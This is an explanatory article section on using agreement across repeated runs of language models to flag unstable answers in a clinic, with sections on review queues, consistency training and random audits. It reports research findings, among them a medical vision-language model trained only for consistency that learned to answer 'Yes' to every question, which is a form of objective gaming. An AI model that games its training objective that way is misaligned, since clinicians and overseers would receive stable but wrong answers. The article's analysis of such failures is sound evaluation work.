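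*Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) passed questions from one open model, Phi-4, to another, GPT-OSS, when fewer than four of five runs agreed. This rerouted 45.4% of the questions, and accuracy was 2.8 points higher than with random rerouting. Ding found that passing hard cases to the largest model was counterproductive because that model was no more accurate on them. A clinic can easily check whether a second model would help by running it on the clinic's 160 unstable past cases.

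#### A human reviewer

A flag can stop working when the data change, and reviewers then waste time on the wrong cases. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) used agreement among five prompts to choose which images of bowel tissue a person should check. Sending 30% of the validation images for review raised accuracy on the rest from 40.0% to 45.4%. On images from an outside source, accuracy rose from 34.9% to at most 35.8%. Using the confidence the model stated in a single call instead raised accuracy on the outside images by 3.1 to 8.8 points.

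Most of the agreement signal came from one prompt, which listed the tissue types alphabetically and added reasoning steps and rules for telling them apart. Rewording alone gave only a small signal on the validation images and none on the outside ones, so five prompts can amount to little more than two different tests.

### Reviewers with limited time

Little is known about how reviewers react when software labels a case stable or unstable. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on how inconsistencies, explanations and sources affect people's reliance on an answer, but each participant saw only one response per question. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) cites evidence that seeing an AI system's confidence score can bias people's decisions. Neither paper tested a label based on repeated runs.

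Until someone does, the safest approach is for the pharmacist to choose a drug before seeing the model's answer or the reason for the referral. Otherwise, seeing "unstable" might lead the pharmacist to reject the model's answer, which is right in 100 of the 160 flagged cases. After many such cases, the pharmacist might also start approving the model's answers out of habit.

Chow's rule gives every referral the same cost, but the cost rises when the reviewer is busy. Suppose the pharmacist can review 200 cases in an eight-hour day, and that arrivals and review times vary randomly. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from referral to decision is

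1 / (capacity − referrals)

With 160 referrals a day, this is 1/40 of an eight-hour day, or 12 minutes. With 190 referrals, it is 48 minutes. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) therefore makes the penalty for a referral depend on the current load.

*Queue & AI* (2026) concludes that a reviewer with too little time should raise the risk threshold for checking, let more low- and medium-risk drafts through and spend less effort on the ones still checked. This helps manage the queue, but more errors reach patients on busy days. A clinic with a fixed limit on errors would have to add reviewers, delay answers or accept fewer questions.

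Reviewers also make more mistakes as they tire, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises fixed deferral thresholds for ignoring this. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes that the clinic plot each day's workload against missed errors and wrong approvals, and keep the workload below the point where these mistakes begin to rise.

### Training a model to be consistent

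Training can remove a model's flips without removing its errors, as it did when Khan and L retrained Laya.

Liu and colleagues compared eight ways to reduce order sensitivity. The most efficient, tree attention, isolates the options from one another in a similar way. Across seven test sets, it reduced how often the model gave different answers to two orderings of the same question from 12.7% to zero. Accuracy was 67.9% with and without it.

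This is an improvement for anyone who needs a predictable model, and the share of questions answered correctly in every order rose from 57.5% to 67.9%. But the model now gets the other 32.1% wrong in every order, so a clinic using it would need to vary something other than the order of the options to detect these errors.

#### Medical image models

Training can also reduce errors. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) show this in *Consistent but Dangerous*, using yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They trained two versions of MedGemma-4B to give the same answer to paraphrases of a question, adapting five of its 34 layers in one version and all 34 in the other. The table combines their published counts and accuracies for 861 questions from a Spanish dataset.

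| Version | Questions with a flip | Total errors | Stable errors | Wrong share of stable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% | 497 | 78 | 49% |
| Five layers adapted | 44% | 244 | 19 | 4% |
| All layers adapted | 24% | 504 | 368 | 56% |

Choosing by flips alone would favor the last version, which makes about as many errors as the original but repeats most of them. The version with five adapted layers halved the errors. Sadanandan and Behzadan's *PSF-Med* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger test. Accuracy on the Spanish data was 59.0% for the original, 82.1% with five layers adapted and 40.0% with all layers adapted.

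Even the better version needs caution, because 463 of its 486 stable answers stayed the same when the researchers removed the X-ray. Nearly all of those 463 were right, so the model had probably learned which answers usually go with which questions, as SlideChat had. At a hospital with different patients, answers produced this way could be stable but wrong.

The training objective also matters. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model trained only for consistency learned to answer "Yes" to every question. Also rewarding correct answers prevented this. On 158 questions, flips fell from 23 to 7, but errors rose from about 25 to 28, so at least 21 of the 28 errors were on questions without a flip.

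#### Training on the model's own votes

Some developers train a model on questions without known answers by rewarding whatever answer most of its samples give. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) show that the model then locks into one answer for each question, and that on hard questions this answer is often wrong. When two answers start out close, random variation in the first few batches largely decides which one wins. In one simulation, the answer that started second won 30% of the time. In the question sets they kept training on, none of the 1,792 locked answers changed.

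A model trained this way could name linagliptin in all eight runs because of an accident early in training. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement on competition mathematics rose during such training without a matching rise in accuracy.

#### Telling removed errors from frozen ones

A team can test for this by running the old and new models on the same labelled cases, with the same changes and number of runs. It then follows the errors that used to flip. Here are two invented outcomes for the clinic's 60 unstable errors:

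| Result after training | Errors mostly removed | Errors mostly frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | 45 | 5 |
| Stable and wrong | 5 | 45 |
| Still unstable | 10 | 10 |

The flip rate is the same in both columns, but if the original 40 stable errors also remain, the first model has 45 stable errors and the second has 85. The team should also check the 100 unstable right answers, because training can turn them into stable errors.

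The team should also try the new model on edits that ought to change the answer, such as a different filtration rate.

### Signs that the signal is failing

| Sign | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer flags but no fewer errors | The model repeats its errors, or the software no longer changes the input | Labelled past cases and the actual prompts |
| More errors in audits of stable cases | New kinds of patients, or a new model | Errors by department and model version |
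| More unreadable replies, or sudden near-total agreement | Broken answer parsing | A sample of raw replies |
| A new model version | An update by the provider | All past cases, before the new version goes live |

The number of flagged cases will normally vary from day to day. With 1,000 independent cases a day and a true flag rate of 16%, it will fall between about 137 and 183 on 95% of days. A count of 120 would justify an investigation, even though fewer flags mean less work for staff.

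Parsing failures can raise or lower the flag rate. In *PSF-Med*, 3.2% to 8.7% of replies had no usable yes or no, usually because the model hedged, refused or went off topic. Counting all such replies as "no" would make them look like agreement, while counting each one as a new answer would make them all cause flags.

A new model version can change the flag rate even if accuracy stays the same. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question from Qwen3-14B. All ten fell into one group of similar answers on 1.0% of questions before post-training and on 28.5% after it. The figure was 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 0.5% for another model with a different training recipe. A team therefore can't predict an update's effect just from knowing that it includes more post-training.

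### Auditing stable cases

The pharmacist sees only deferred cases, so the clinic has no verdicts on the other 840. If the number of wrong answers that stay stable under harmless input changes doubled from 40 to 80 a day, neither the flag rate nor the pharmacist's records would change. The clinic therefore has to send some stable cases for review and choose them at random, because complaints and unusual-looking answers would lead it to errors that people already notice.

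To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error when the true error rate is r, the clinic needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

stable cases, rounded up.

| True error rate among stable answers | Cases to review |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

This clinic needs to know whether its error rate has risen. It already expects 4.8% of its stable answers to be wrong, so finding one error wouldn't tell it much. Suppose the rate rises to 10%, as it did in the example with more complex patients. If the clinic reviewed 150 cases and raised an alarm at 13 or more errors, it would detect the rise about three times in four, with a false alarm less than 5% of the time. Detecting a smaller rise, to 7%, would take more than 600 cases.

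Reviewing 30 stable cases a day gives 150 in a five-day week. Together with the 160 referrals, these audits would fill most of the pharmacist's day, but nobody is waiting for the results, so the pharmacist can do them when the queue is empty. They shouldn't wait until the end of the week, though, because a wrong answer that has already reached a doctor needs a quick correction.

Reviewers miss some errors, so the audit undercounts wrong answers. *Flow-by-Flow* recommends planting known errors among the cases to measure what share the reviewers catch. If they catch 80% of the planted errors and find that 4% of stable answers are wrong, the true rate is probably closer to 5%.
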